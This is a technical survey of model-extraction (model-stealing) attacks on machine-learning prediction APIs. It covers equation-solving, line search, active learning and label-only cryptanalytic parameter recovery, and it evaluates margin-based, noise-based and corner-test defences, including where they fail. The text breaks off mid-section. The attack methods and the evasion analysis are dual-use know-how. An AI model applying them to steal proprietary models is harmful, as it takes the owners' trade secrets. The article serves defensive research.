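# Defending Machine-Learning APIs Against Model Extraction by Measuring Distance to the Decision Boundary, and How These Defences Are Evaded

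## Extracting a model from an API that returns only labels

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model through its public interface. A company keeps its trained model on its own servers and sells access through a prediction API. The client sends an input, the server returns the model's answer, and the client usually pays by the query. Anyone who collects enough answers can train a replica on them, or in some cases solve for the original's parameters. The replica then does the same job for free. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, mention that attackers can also use the replica to rework a phishing email until it gets past the filter, or to learn about the private training data. According to Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, models count as trade secrets, and once one has leaked, the owner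 has no legal means of protecting it.

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with one predicted class, and the decision boundary separates these regions. Many extraction attacks send a lot of queries close to the boundary, so several proposed defences measure an input's distance to it. Researchers have used this measurement in two settings. In the first, an owner checks incoming queries, and the owner's own server computes every number the check relies on. In the second, an owner queries somebody else's model to find out whether it is a stolen copy, and the numbers come from the alleged thief.

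### What the client sees, and what the attacker wants

For each input, a classifier computes a score for each class. These class scores start as logits, which can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so its prediction changes exactly where the two highest scores tie.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) lists five levels of output an API can return, from least to most informative: the predicted label alone, the label with its probability, the top few labels with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw logits. A predicted label returned alone is called a hard label. With two classes, it carries one bit per query.

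*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all returned confidence scores as well as labels from their classification models at the time. This information is now seven years old and may not describe current products.

The attacker in this literature can send any input and record the answer. Zheng and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the type of model and its training settings, reasoning that good architectures for common tasks are public knowledge. This assumption favours the attacker, which is the safer way to err when testing a defence. The attacker can't make unlimited queries, since each one costs money and adds to the risk of exposure. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalise this as a game in which the attacker makes at most q queries, then submits a replica,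 and wins if the replica's error is no greater than a fixed ε. An attack has confidence γ if it wins with probability at least γ, whichever model of the given type the server holds.

How to score the replica is less obvious than it looks. Write f for the original, f′ for the replica and y for the true answer, and take N evaluation inputs. Then

Extraction rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f′(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[f′(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

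where 1[…] equals one if the statement in the brackets holds and zero if it doesn't. Extraction rate, which many papers call fidelity, measures agreement with the original, mistakes included. Suppose the original gets 90 of 100 inputs right. A perfect copy reproduces its ten errors, for an extraction rate of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Another model might also get 90 right but fail on ten different inputs. Its accuracy is identical, yet it agrees with the original on only 80. A thief who just wants a working product cares about accuracy. One who wants to rehearse attacks on the original needs the extraction rate. Both figures depend on the evaluation inputs, and a replica that agrees almost perfectly on random noise may do worse on real photographs.

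### Why owners hide the scores

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows what a score can give away. It multiplies each of the d features of an input by a weight, adds a constant, and squashes the sum into a probability:

a(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d,  p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x)))

If the API returns p, the client can recover a(x) as ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer then gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns a₀ to a_d, so d + 1 suitably independent queries determine them all. With two features, the input (0, 0) gives a₀, (1, 0) gives a₀ + a₁, and (0, 1) gives a₀ + a₂, so three queries and two subtractions recover the model. A model with 100 features takes 101 queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues credit this attack to 2016 work by Tramèr and others, and note that it relies heavily on the extra information in the answer.

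Related methods can extract far bigger models when the API returns raw outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), by Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues, describes such an attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

Equation-solving no longer works when the API returns only labels, because each query gives an inequality instead of an equation. The query (0, 0), for example, now reveals the sign of a₀ but not its size. For a while, many researchers considered returning only labels a defence in itself.

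### Finding the boundary by halving

Each label gives the attacker only an inequality, but a series of well-chosen queries can narrow down where the decision boundary lies. Suppose a model takes a single number between 0 and 1 and answers "approve" above a hidden threshold of 0.37 and "reject" below it. The attacker knows that 0 is rejected and 1 is approved, so the threshold lies somewhere between. A query at 0.5 returns "approve", which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5. A query at 0.25 returns "reject", which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. A third query, at 0.375, returns "approve", which leaves 0.25 to 0.375, an interval of width 0.125.

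Each query halves the remaining interval, so after k queries its width is 1/2ᵏ. Ten queries narrow it 1,024-fold, and twenty narrow it about a million-fold. The attacker needs about log₂(1/ε) queries to reach a precision of ε. An attacker who can't choose the inputs and gets labels only for randomly drawn ones needs on the order of 1/ε, which is roughly a thousand where the line search needs ten.

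The same search works with more than one feature. Given any two inputs with different labels, the attacker can search along the straight line between them to find a point on the decision boundary, to whatever precision the API's arithmetic allows. After five halvings, every further query is at most 1/32 of the line's length from the boundary, and later queries are much closer.

Extracting the whole model takes more than one boundary point. The simplest case with many features is the halfspace, a classifier whose boundary is a flat sheet through the origin: f(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩), where w is a unit vector perpendicular to the sheet. Extracting it means finding a vector within distance ε of w. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Alabdulmohsin and others that does this with about 2d·log(1/ε) label queries. That figure is experimental, not a proven bound, but a rough count explains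 why it grows as d·log(1/ε). Fixing the sheet's tilt takes d − 1 points on it, and finding each one takes a line search of about log(1/ε) queries.

With 100 features, ε = 0.001 and a base-2 logarithm, the formula gives about 2,000 queries. Equation-solving with scores took 101 for a comparable linear model. Hiding the scores therefore makes the attacker send about twenty times as many queries, but these are still cheap at cloud prices. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted most halfspaces for about nine cents' worth of Amazon queries, at 2019 rates.

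### Extraction as active learning

The halfspace algorithm was an active learning method before it was used as an attack. Active learning is a branch of machine learning for problems where labels are expensive. An ordinary learner receives a set of labelled examples, while an active learner chooses examples and requests their labels one at a time, to reduce the number of labels needed. In a variant called query synthesis, the learner can also create new inputs. Human annotators can't always make sense of these inputs, but an API labels them like any others.

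Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that a query-synthesis learner is already an extraction attack. If the learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, an attacker who runs the same program against the API gets the same guarantee with the same number of queries. Results on learning a model from few label queries therefore also apply to stealing one.

Active learning also works for curved boundaries, whose shape can't be determined from a handful of points. For kernel support vector machines, a type of classifier with curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had the attacker first train a rough replica. The attacker then generates random candidate inputs, queries the API only for the one closest to the replica's boundary, and retrains the replica. The attacker uses the replica's boundary because the original's isn't visible. As the replica improves, its boundary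 moves closer to the original's, and so do the queries. They report an improvement of between 5 and 224 times over the earlier method, which used several queries for every line search.

### Neural networks: trained replicas

Most published extraction attacks on neural networks copy the model's behaviour rather than its parameters. The attacker gathers inputs, has the API label them, and trains a substitute model on the results. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Many of these methods work with hard labels only, using anywhere from a modest number of queries to more than a million.

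The published results don't support a general estimate of the extraction rate these attacks reach with a given number of labels, because the papers differ in what the attacker knows about the training data and architecture and in the measures they report. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction can be compared with one another. Many of these attacks start from ordinary images, some of them unrelated to the original model's task, and have less need to search for the decision boundary.

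### Neural networks: recovered parameters

Cryptographers have tried to extract the parameters themselves, treating the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. They attack networks built from ReLU units, neurons that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into patches. Within each patch the same neurons are switched on, so the network is linear and the decision boundary is flat. The boundary usually bends where it crosses into a new patch, because a neuron switches on or off there.

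Bends in the decision boundary make label-only recovery possible. A point where the top two classes tie does not directly reveal anything about the network's interior, but a bend in the boundary marks where a neuron switches on or off. The attack of Carlini and colleagues finds a boundary point by line search, follows the flat piece until it bends, and records the location. Bends from the same first-layer neuron lie on one hyperplane, whose orientation gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. A separate step determines the sign. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can account for its effect and repeat the process for each deeper layer.

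The practical limits of label-only extraction have shifted nearly every year. In 2024 Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first attack that recovers an equivalent network from labels alone, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They tested it on networks with up to about 100,000 parameters but no more than four hidden neurons, using between roughly 160,000 and 107 million queries. Carlini and colleagues describe the query count as polynomial, meaning it grows at a manageable rate, but Chen and colleagues' own estimate contains a factor of 2ⁿ for n neurons, which doubles with every neuron added.

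In October 2024 Carlini and colleagues claimed to extract a model with a polynomial number of queries and in polynomial time, and reported recovering 935,370 parameters of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Two later papers by a Japanese group considerably weakened these claims.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, studied neurons that are switched on for almost every input. If a neuron never switches, it leaves no bend for the attack to find. The attack then can't recover the neuron's weights, but can't ignore them because they affect every later layer. In the deeper layers of trained networks, the number of queries needed before certain neurons switched grew exponentially with depth. The paper also proposes inferring the combined effect of such a neuron from bends in the next layer,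 which reproduces the original model's answers as long as the neuron stays on.

The other objection is that the sign-recovery step in the CIFAR-10 experiment read the network's internal states directly, which no API client can do (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). A later version of the Carlini paper adds a run that uses only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights were specially arranged, not learned from data.

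In September 2026, researchers reported what was, to their knowledge, the first complete label-only recovery of trained deep networks. The targets were classifiers for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The extracted copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Agreement on real images would need a separate test, partly because the attack left out neurons that noise activates at most 1% of the time, and these could matter more on real digits.

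The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the smaller networks and about 106 billion for the larger ones. At the $0.0001 that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list for an online Amazon prediction in 2019, those queries would cost roughly $530,000 and $10.6 million. The networks have only around 14,000 parameters and could be trained on a laptop. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit arbitrary real-valued inputs, which an API that accepts only ordinary image files does not allow. The target must be a fully connected ReLU network that runs at high numerical precision. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not require knowing the architecture, but it needs raw outputs.

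As of autumn 2026, recovering a trained network's exact parameters from labels is possible for very small networks, but it takes enormous effort. The commercial risk comes from trained replicas, which can be useful without being exact.

### The bet behind the defences

Boundary-distance defences assume, as Zheng and colleagues state, that most extraction attacks use fine-tuned queries near the decision boundary and that most queries from normal users lie far from it. If both hold, an owner can alter responses near the boundary, for instance by randomising labels as BDPL does, with little effect on honest clients. These defences can still be used when the API hides scores from clients, because the server still computes them.

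The claim that attackers' queries cluster near the decision boundary is well founded for methods that search for it. Line search is designed to converge on the boundary, active selection tends to move towards it, and cryptanalytic recovery makes nearly all its queries there. In the 2026 experiments of Ito and colleagues, each recorded bend in the boundary took about 265,000 queries, because the attacker has to measure the boundary's tilt on both sides of the bend, one input dimension at a time, and there were 784 dimensions. When an attack trains a replica on ordinary images, its queries need not cluster near the boundary.

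How often honest users send queries near the decision boundary depends on the service. A model that screens loan applications may well receive borderline cases, where a wrong answer does the most harm. With image classifiers, a tiny, well-chosen change to a photograph can flip its label (the altered photograph is called an adversarial example), so even an honest user's photograph can lie very close to the boundary in some direction. The defender therefore needs a distance measure that is small for attack queries and usually larger for honest ones, and has to check for each model whether such a gap exists.

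Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that service providers can monitor queries, perturb outputs and limit access, but they don't document a commercial API that measures distance to the boundary. The published experiments can't show whether one exists, so for now these defences are best regarded as research proposals. Zheng and colleagues, for example, tested BDPL on a desktop computer, with models they had trained themselves on public data about mushrooms and census respondents.

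## Using the two highest class scores to flag queries near the boundary

Even if an API returns only labels, its owner can read the class scores on the server. The simplest boundary check needs only one subtraction per query, the highest score minus the second-highest, and a small difference suggests that the query lies near the decision boundary. The owner can also trust these scores, whereas a thief can rescale the scores used in an ownership test without changing any labels.

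### The top-two margin

Write z₁ and z₂ for a query's highest and second-highest logits, and p₁ and p₂ for the matching probabilities. The top-two margin is

m = z₁ − z₂ in logits, or M = p₁ − p₂ in probabilities.

Softmax keeps the scores in the same order and turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so p₁/p₂ = eᵐ and

M = p₁ · (1 − e⁻ᵐ)

Since p₁ is never zero, M and m are both zero exactly on the decision boundary between the two leading classes. A tie below the top class has no effect on the label. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the second and third classes are tied, but the margin is still 0.7.

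Logits of 2, 1.5 and −1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.604, 0.366 and 0.030. The margin is 0.5 in logits and 0.238 in probabilities.

The probability margin and the logit margin are both zero at the boundary, but they can rank queries differently by how near they are to it. Suppose one query has leading probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and another has 0.20 and 0.12 with the rest spread thinly over many classes. The second query looks nearer by probability margin (0.08 against 0.10), but the first looks nearer by logit margin (about 0.20 against 0.51). Probability margins also bunch up far from the boundary, because they can't exceed 1. In a two-class model, a logit margin of 5 gives a probability margin of 0.987, and doubling the logit margin to 10 adds only 0.013.

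### Why the highest score alone is a weaker signal

Some defences use only the highest probability and treat a low value as a sign that the query is near the boundary. With two classes this works as well as using the margin, since M = 2p₁ − 1. With more classes, queries with the same top probability can have very different margins. For example, the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) have a margin of 0.01, while a top score of 0.50 followed by ten classes at 0.05 each has a margin of 0.45. A very small change to the first query may change its label, but in the second the leading class is ten times as probable as any other. A rule that flags every query with a top score below 0.6 would flag both, even though only the first has a small margin.

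A low threshold on the top score also misses some boundary points. At a tie, the two highest probabilities are equal and sum to at most 1, so neither exceeds 0.5, and a rule that flags every top score up to 0.5 catches all exact ties. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.3 to flag fewer honest users, the rule will miss a query with scores (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which is exactly on the boundary.

Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, ranks the first pair of examples in the wrong order. It is about 0.74 for (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and 1.84 for the query with ten weak rivals, so the query with the wide margin looks more doubtful. This matters because several defences combine entropy with the margin. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) does so to choose near-boundary inputs for an ownership test of graph neural networks, which are models that classify the nodes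 of a network. Its printed formula seems to contain a sign error. The formula subtracts the higher logit from the lower and then replaces negative results with zero, so the margin term is always zero and only entropy affects the choice. With the sign reversed, the formula matches the paper's description.

### From margin to distance

The margin is a difference in scores, whereas the owner of a boundary-sensitive zone wants to know how far the input would have to move. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the distance from an input x to the boundary between classes i and j as the size of the smallest change δ that makes their scores tie:

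d = min ‖δ‖ such that fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ)

Computing this exactly is intractable for deep networks. They approximate it by treating the scores as if they changed in straight lines around x. Write m(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) for the logit margin and g for its gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes as each input feature increases. A small change δ alters the margin by about ⟨g, δ⟩, so a tie requires

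m(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩ = 0

The shortest route to a tie runs directly against the gradient. A step of length t in that direction lowers the margin by t·‖g‖, and the margin reaches zero when t·‖g‖ = m(x). The first-order estimate of the distance is therefore

d ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖

For a linear model, dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gives the exact distance to the boundary, because the scores change in straight lines. Suppose the margin is m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, where x₁ and x₂ are the two features. At the point (3, 4), the margin is 20 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the distance is 20/5 = 4. Moving 4 units against the gradient leads to (0.6, 0.8), where the margin is zero.

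The formula also works for other distance measures if the gradient's norm is changed to match. Researchers studying adversarial examples often measure a change by the largest shift in any single feature. The matching norm is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, here 7, so the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86.

In a deep network the gradient differs from one input to the next. A margin of 2 means a distance of 4 where the gradient norm is 0.5, but a distance of 0.2 where it is 10. A single threshold on the margin therefore corresponds to different distances for different queries.

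Dividing by the gradient can also change which rival class appears to have the nearest boundary. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 1, and the third class trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 6. The estimated distance to the boundary is 2 for the runner-up but 0.5 for the third class. A careful check would compute the estimate for every rival and take the smallest.

The correction requires extra computation. The margin comes with the prediction, but the gradient needs a backward pass through the network for each query, plus another for each additional rival class. Elsayed and colleagues used the estimate to train networks with wide margins, so they needed these extra passes only during training, whereas a query check would need them for every customer. The estimate also ignores curvature. In a ReLU network, which is linear within each of many regions of the input space,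 the estimate is exact if everything within the estimated distance lies in the same region. Otherwise it can be too high or too low.

Unlike the raw margin, the corrected estimate doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. If an owner multiplies all the logits by ten, the raw margin grows tenfold, but so does the gradient, and their ratio stays the same. Distances measured at a hidden layer instead of the input do depend on scale. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that rescaling a ReLU network's internal activations can change those distances without changing any label, and normalises them for that reason.

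### How well the raw margin ranks distances

An owner may not need the true distance if the raw margin ranks queries in the same order, because any cut-off on distance then has an equivalent cut-off on the margin. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call this matching order margin consistency. They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for a margin threshold to separate near inputs from far ones perfectly, whatever distance cut-off the owner chooses.

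There is some reason to expect the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, to roughly track distance to the boundary. The last step of most classifiers is linear. The network turns the input into a list of features, then computes each class's logit z as a weighted sum of those features, with weights w. In this feature space, the distance to the boundary between classes i and j is exactly (zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. The owner can compute the denominators in advance, so this needs no backward pass. If the denominators are all equal, the distance to the nearest boundary is proportional to the logit margin. However, the earlier layers can stretch some parts of the input space more than others, so how well the margin tracks distance in input space has to be measured.

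Ngnawé and colleagues tested how closely the margin between the two highest class scores tracks distance to the boundary in 32 image classifiers, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They estimated each image's distance with an attack that searches for the nearest point on the boundary. They then compared the rankings by margin and by distance using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Thirty models scored between 0.68 and 0.85, and the other two scored 0.28 and 0.43. A τ of 0.28 means that the margin orders about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

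They also tested whether the margin could flag images near the boundary. They counted an image as near if changing each pixel's brightness by at most 8/255 of its range could flip the label, and set the threshold to catch 95% of these images. For the thirty better models, this threshold also flagged between 12% and 33% of the images that were farther away. For the other two, it flagged about 83%, which is close to useless. Training a small extra network to use the model's features to predict distance to the boundary cut false alarms for these two models to 51% and 33%.

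Even an accurate alarm would flag queries from honest customers. The model with the fewest false alarms classified 61.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 28.9% both correctly and robustly against changes of that size. About a third of the images, none of which came from an attacker, were therefore classified correctly but still near the boundary.

All 32 models had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes. In an ordinary image classifier, the true distance is tiny for nearly every photograph, so it hardly distinguishes one from another. For such a classifier, the raw margin may serve an extraction defence better than an accurate distance would, because a clear photograph can have a large margin even when the boundary is nearby, while a line search ends at a point where the margin is almost zero. Ngnawé and colleagues left specially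 crafted inputs to future work, but they found that the adversarial examples from their distance search had margins well below the alarm thresholds.

### How close one attack's queries came to the boundary

If the top-two margin can identify attack queries, those queries should have small margins. *SCME* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers to measure this directly. Its extraction attack uses no real data. A generator network produces synthetic images, and a step called Mixup blends two of them with weights λ and 1 − λ. The idea is that an image halfway between two classes should fall near the boundary. The attacker sends the blended images to the target and trains a replica on its answers.

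To check that the blending worked, they introduced a Boundary Value, which adds up the probability margins of the queries:

BV = Σ (p₁ − p₂)

A lower sum of margins means the queries are nearer the boundary. The sum grows with the number of queries, and dividing by that number gives the average margin. For 10,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, Liu and colleagues report sums of 9,470 without Mixup and 8,717 with it, or average margins of 0.947 and 0.872. An earlier attack they used for comparison had average margins of 0.915 without augmentation and 0.901 with it.

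They take this as evidence that Mixup produces queries close to the boundary. Mixup does bring them closer, but an average margin of 0.872 is still far from the boundary. A query whose top two probabilities are 0.93 and 0.06 has about that margin. Because no margin can exceed 1, at most about one query in seven could have had a margin below 0.1. A defence that flagged everything under 0.1 would therefore have missed at least 85% of the attack's queries.

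The attack still worked. With a budget of 100,000 label-only queries on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples built on the replica fooled the original about 91% of the time. This figure measures how useful the replica is for further attacks, not the extraction rate. Liu and colleagues don't report the average margin of real photographs, which an owner would need to tell whether the attack stood out from normal traffic.

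### Adding noise to the scores

A simple way for the owner to act on the scores is to add random noise to them before picking the label. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, did this for every query. They added a separate draw of Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each class probability.

Adding noise to the scores mainly affects queries near the boundary, even without a boundary check. When only two classes are in contention, the noise reverses their order with probability Φ(−M/(σ√2)), where M is the margin between their scores, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each score, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At σ = 0.01, a query with a margin of 0.005 gets the wrong label about 36% of the time, while a query with a margin of 0.05 gets the wrong label about once in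 5,000 queries. Small noise therefore often changes the labels that a line search relies on but rarely changes confident ones.

The defence was meant to stop attackers who want adversarial examples. Adding noise at σ = 0.001 cut the success rate of Sign-OPT, an attack that needs only labels, from 100% to zero on ImageNet (a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes). On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 81% to 7%. Aithal and Li saw almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images up to σ = 0.02.

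Stronger noise would stop more attacks but also spoil more honest answers. In a follow-up, Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, confined the noise to queries on which the model is unsure. Their defence has two settings, a confidence threshold θ and a noise level σ. For a query with class probabilities F(x), the server uses

F(x) if the highest probability is above θ, and F(x) + V otherwise,

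where V is a fresh Gaussian draw for every class. An API that returns scores clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. An API that returns labels gives the class that comes out on top after the noise.

Boundary Defense adds noise only when the highest score is below a threshold, so it has the weakness described earlier. With the settings Aithal and Li recommend for ImageNet, a threshold of θ = 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.1, it adds no noise when the top two classes tie at 0.45. When the highest score is below the threshold, the noise will often make the API return a class unrelated to the picture, because the largest of a thousand independent draws is typically about 0.32, which is more than any of the original scores. The same noise has much less effect with ten classes, where probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 swap places only about 8% of the time.

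The defence reduced accuracy only slightly. At σ = 0.1 and thresholds up to 0.3, the ImageNet models lost about one percentage point, ranging from 0.5 for one standard network to 1.5 for another. With thresholds above 0.6, the loss was close to five points. The MNIST (handwritten digit) models and a strong CIFAR-10 model lost almost nothing, though a weaker CIFAR-10 model lost up to 1.5 points. These figures slightly understate the effect on honest customers, because low-confidence answers are often wrong already and changing one wrong label to another doesn't lower accuracy. The share of honest customers who receive an altered answer may be noticeably higher than the accuracy loss.

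Aithal and Li tested the defence on 100 ImageNet images, using attacks meant to make the model predict a specific wrong class. The figures are success rates at σ = 0.1.

| Attack | What the API returns | No defence | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, query-limited | Scores | 100% | 69% | 8% |
| SimBA | Scores | 96.5% | 6% | 2% |
| Sign-OPT | Label only | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | Label only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
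| HopSkipJump | Label only | 100% | 34% | 0% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reducing the success rates of the label-only attacks to between 0% and 9% required a threshold of 0.7. SimBA, which uses scores, still succeeded on 15% of CIFAR-10 images.

Attackers who accepted any wrong class were harder to stop. On ImageNet with θ = 0.3, SimBA succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. Raising the threshold to 0.4 cut that to zero. Two-way ties might explain the drop, since an attacker who accepts any wrong class can move towards the nearest one and may cross the boundary while two classes each score above 0.3. Aithal and Li don't test this explanation. Square Attack, another score-based method, still succeeded 30% of the time at 0.4. At 0.6, it succeeded 15% of the time, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

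They also let attackers adapt, by allowing up to ten billion queries instead of ten thousand and by varying the size of the attack's steps. Success rates stayed at 12% or lower with the bigger budgets. Neither change involves repeating the same query and keeping the most common label, which is an obvious response to noise that is fresh each time. Aithal and Li had judged repeated queries impractical in the 2021 paper, but for an attacker trying to detect tiny changes in a very small score. It is easier to find out which of two classes is ahead.

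None of these figures measures protection from extraction. An adversarial attack follows one search path for one picture, and a few wrong answers can misdirect it. An extraction attacker who trains a replica on tens of thousands of labels can tolerate some errors, particularly if most of the queries were high-confidence ones, whose answers Boundary Defense does not alter. Aithal and Li also excluded transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model and uses it to build the adversarial examples. Training that substitute is model extraction. Testing the defence against extraction would require training replicas on its noisy answers and reporting their extraction rates.

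### The margin as part of an extraction defence

Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, did use the top-two margin against extraction, as one ingredient of a larger system. Each query gets a suspicion score

U(x) = α₁(1 − p₁) + α₂H(x) + α₃(1 − M(x)) + α₄s(x)

where H is the entropy and s measures how much the model's prediction varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The owner chooses the weights α using validation data and flags queries whose score exceeds a threshold. The system also watches how often each client sends queries and how varied they are. It then adds noise to the answers at one of three levels, depending on the suspicion score, so even the least suspicious queries receive a little.

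The weights need to be chosen carefully because entropy can outweigh the margin. With equal weights and the last term left out, the nearly tied query (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) would score 2.23, while the query with ten weak rivals would score 2.89 and look more suspicious, even though it is farther from a tie.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested three extraction attacks on four image datasets. Two of the attacks, JBDA-TR and Cloudleak, generate queries with techniques for making adversarial examples, and the third, KnockoffNet, sends ordinary images from a different dataset. Detection accuracy ranged from 73% to 96%. When the API returned only labels, the full defence lowered the replicas' accuracy by 7 to 26 percentage points. The largest fall was on MNIST, where the accuracy of a JBDA-TR replica dropped from 91% to 65%, and the smallest was on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the accuracy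 of one dropped from 51% to 44%.

We can't tell how much of this is due to the margin, because Chakraborty and colleagues never tested the system without it. Adversarial training of the original model, another part of the defence, accounted for about 2 of the 26 points on MNIST but 4 of the 7 on the ImageNet subset. The researchers describe the effect on honest clients as minimal but don't say how many of those clients' answers the noise changed. KnockoffNet also doesn't aim its queries at the boundary, yet the system detected them with the highest accuracy of all on MNIST, where the attacker sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier. The detector may have been responding to the unfamiliar pictures, which can also produce uncertain scores.

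## Testing for a nearby boundary with labels alone

Margins and gradients aren't available for every classifier. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits, has no gradient to divide by. Zheng and colleagues wanted a defence that an owner could add to any two-class model without access to its internals, so BDPL uses only the model's labels. The server changes the query slightly, runs the model again and checks whether the label changes. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* extended the method to models with more than two classes.

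### The boundary-sensitive zone

The owner chooses a distance Δ, and every input closer to the decision boundary than Δ belongs to the boundary-sensitive zone:

Z_Δ = {x : dist(x, f) < Δ}

Here dist(x, f) is the distance from x to the nearest point on the boundary of the model f. BDPL randomises labels inside this zone. Setting Δ too small leaves part of the boundary unprotected, while setting it too large alters honest clients' answers for no benefit. Zheng (2021), in *Towards Privacy Protection In the Era of Adversarial Machine Learning*, uses Δ = 1/8 as a compromise for tabular datasets on mushrooms and survey respondents, but warns that owners will need to adjust it. Features in these datasets run from −1 to 1, so 1/8 is one-sixteenth of a feature's range.

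The zone's shape depends on how the owner measures distance. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features, while L1 distance is the sum of their absolute values. Changing two features by 0.1 each moves the input about 0.14 in Euclidean distance and 0.2 in L1 distance.

### The corner test

A query lies in the zone if some point within Δ of it has a different label. Infinitely many points lie within Δ, so the corner test checks only a few. It shifts one feature at a time, up by Δ and down by Δ. For a query (a, b) with two features, the shifted inputs are (a + Δ, b), (a − Δ, b), (a, b + Δ) and (a, b − Δ). A query with d features has 2d shifted inputs. If any of them has a different label from the query, the server flags the query.

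Suppose a model answers "approve" when x₁ + x₂ is above zero, and Δ is 0.125. The query (0.05, 0.04) has a sum of 0.09. Lowering either feature by 0.125 makes the sum negative, so the label flips and the server flags the query. The query (0.08, 0.08) has a sum of 0.16, which stays positive when either feature is lowered by 0.125, so the server doesn't flag it. Its L1 distance from the boundary is 0.16, which is outside the zone, but its Euclidean distance is 0.113, so the test misses a query inside the zone if distance is Euclidean.

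### What a flip proves

The Flipping Corner Theorem of Zheng and colleagues covers both directions. Write eᵢ for a step of length one along feature i. The part that always holds is

if f(x + Δeᵢ) ≠ f(x) or f(x − Δeᵢ) ≠ f(x) for some i, then dist(x, f) < Δ

The proof uses the straight line from the query to the corner that flipped, which has length Δ. The label changes somewhere along this line, so the line crosses the boundary at some point b. This point is less than Δ from the query, except in the rare case where the corner lies exactly on the boundary. The nearest boundary point can't be farther away than b. The proof works for flat and curved boundaries, and for Euclidean and L1 distance.

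A flagged query is therefore always close to the boundary, so this half of the theorem rules out false positives. Zheng and colleagues describe the test as free of false negatives, meaning near queries that it fails to flag, but the query (0.08, 0.08) is a false negative for Euclidean distance.

Ruling out false negatives requires the converse, that every query in the zone has at least one corner whose label differs from its own. According to the theorem, this holds for L1 distance. With two features, the points within an L1 distance of Δ from the query form a diamond whose corners are the four inputs the test checks. If a flat boundary cuts through the diamond, at least one corner lies on the far side. The same is true with more features.

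This only works if the boundary is close to flat within the diamond. The proof concludes that some corner is on the other side because the boundary enters the diamond, without mentioning flatness. The assumption is in a footnote, which says that for small Δ the nearby boundary can be treated as a hyperplane, a flat sheet in many dimensions. Without it the claim can fail even with two features. For example, suppose the query is at (0, 0), Δ is 0.125, and the other class occupies a disc of radius 0.01 centred on (0.04, 0.04). The disc is about 0.066 from the query in L1 distance, well under Δ, but all four corners have the query's label.

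### Why the test weakens with many features

Even for a perfectly flat boundary, the corner test can miss most of a Euclidean zone. Let the label depend on the sign of

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + c

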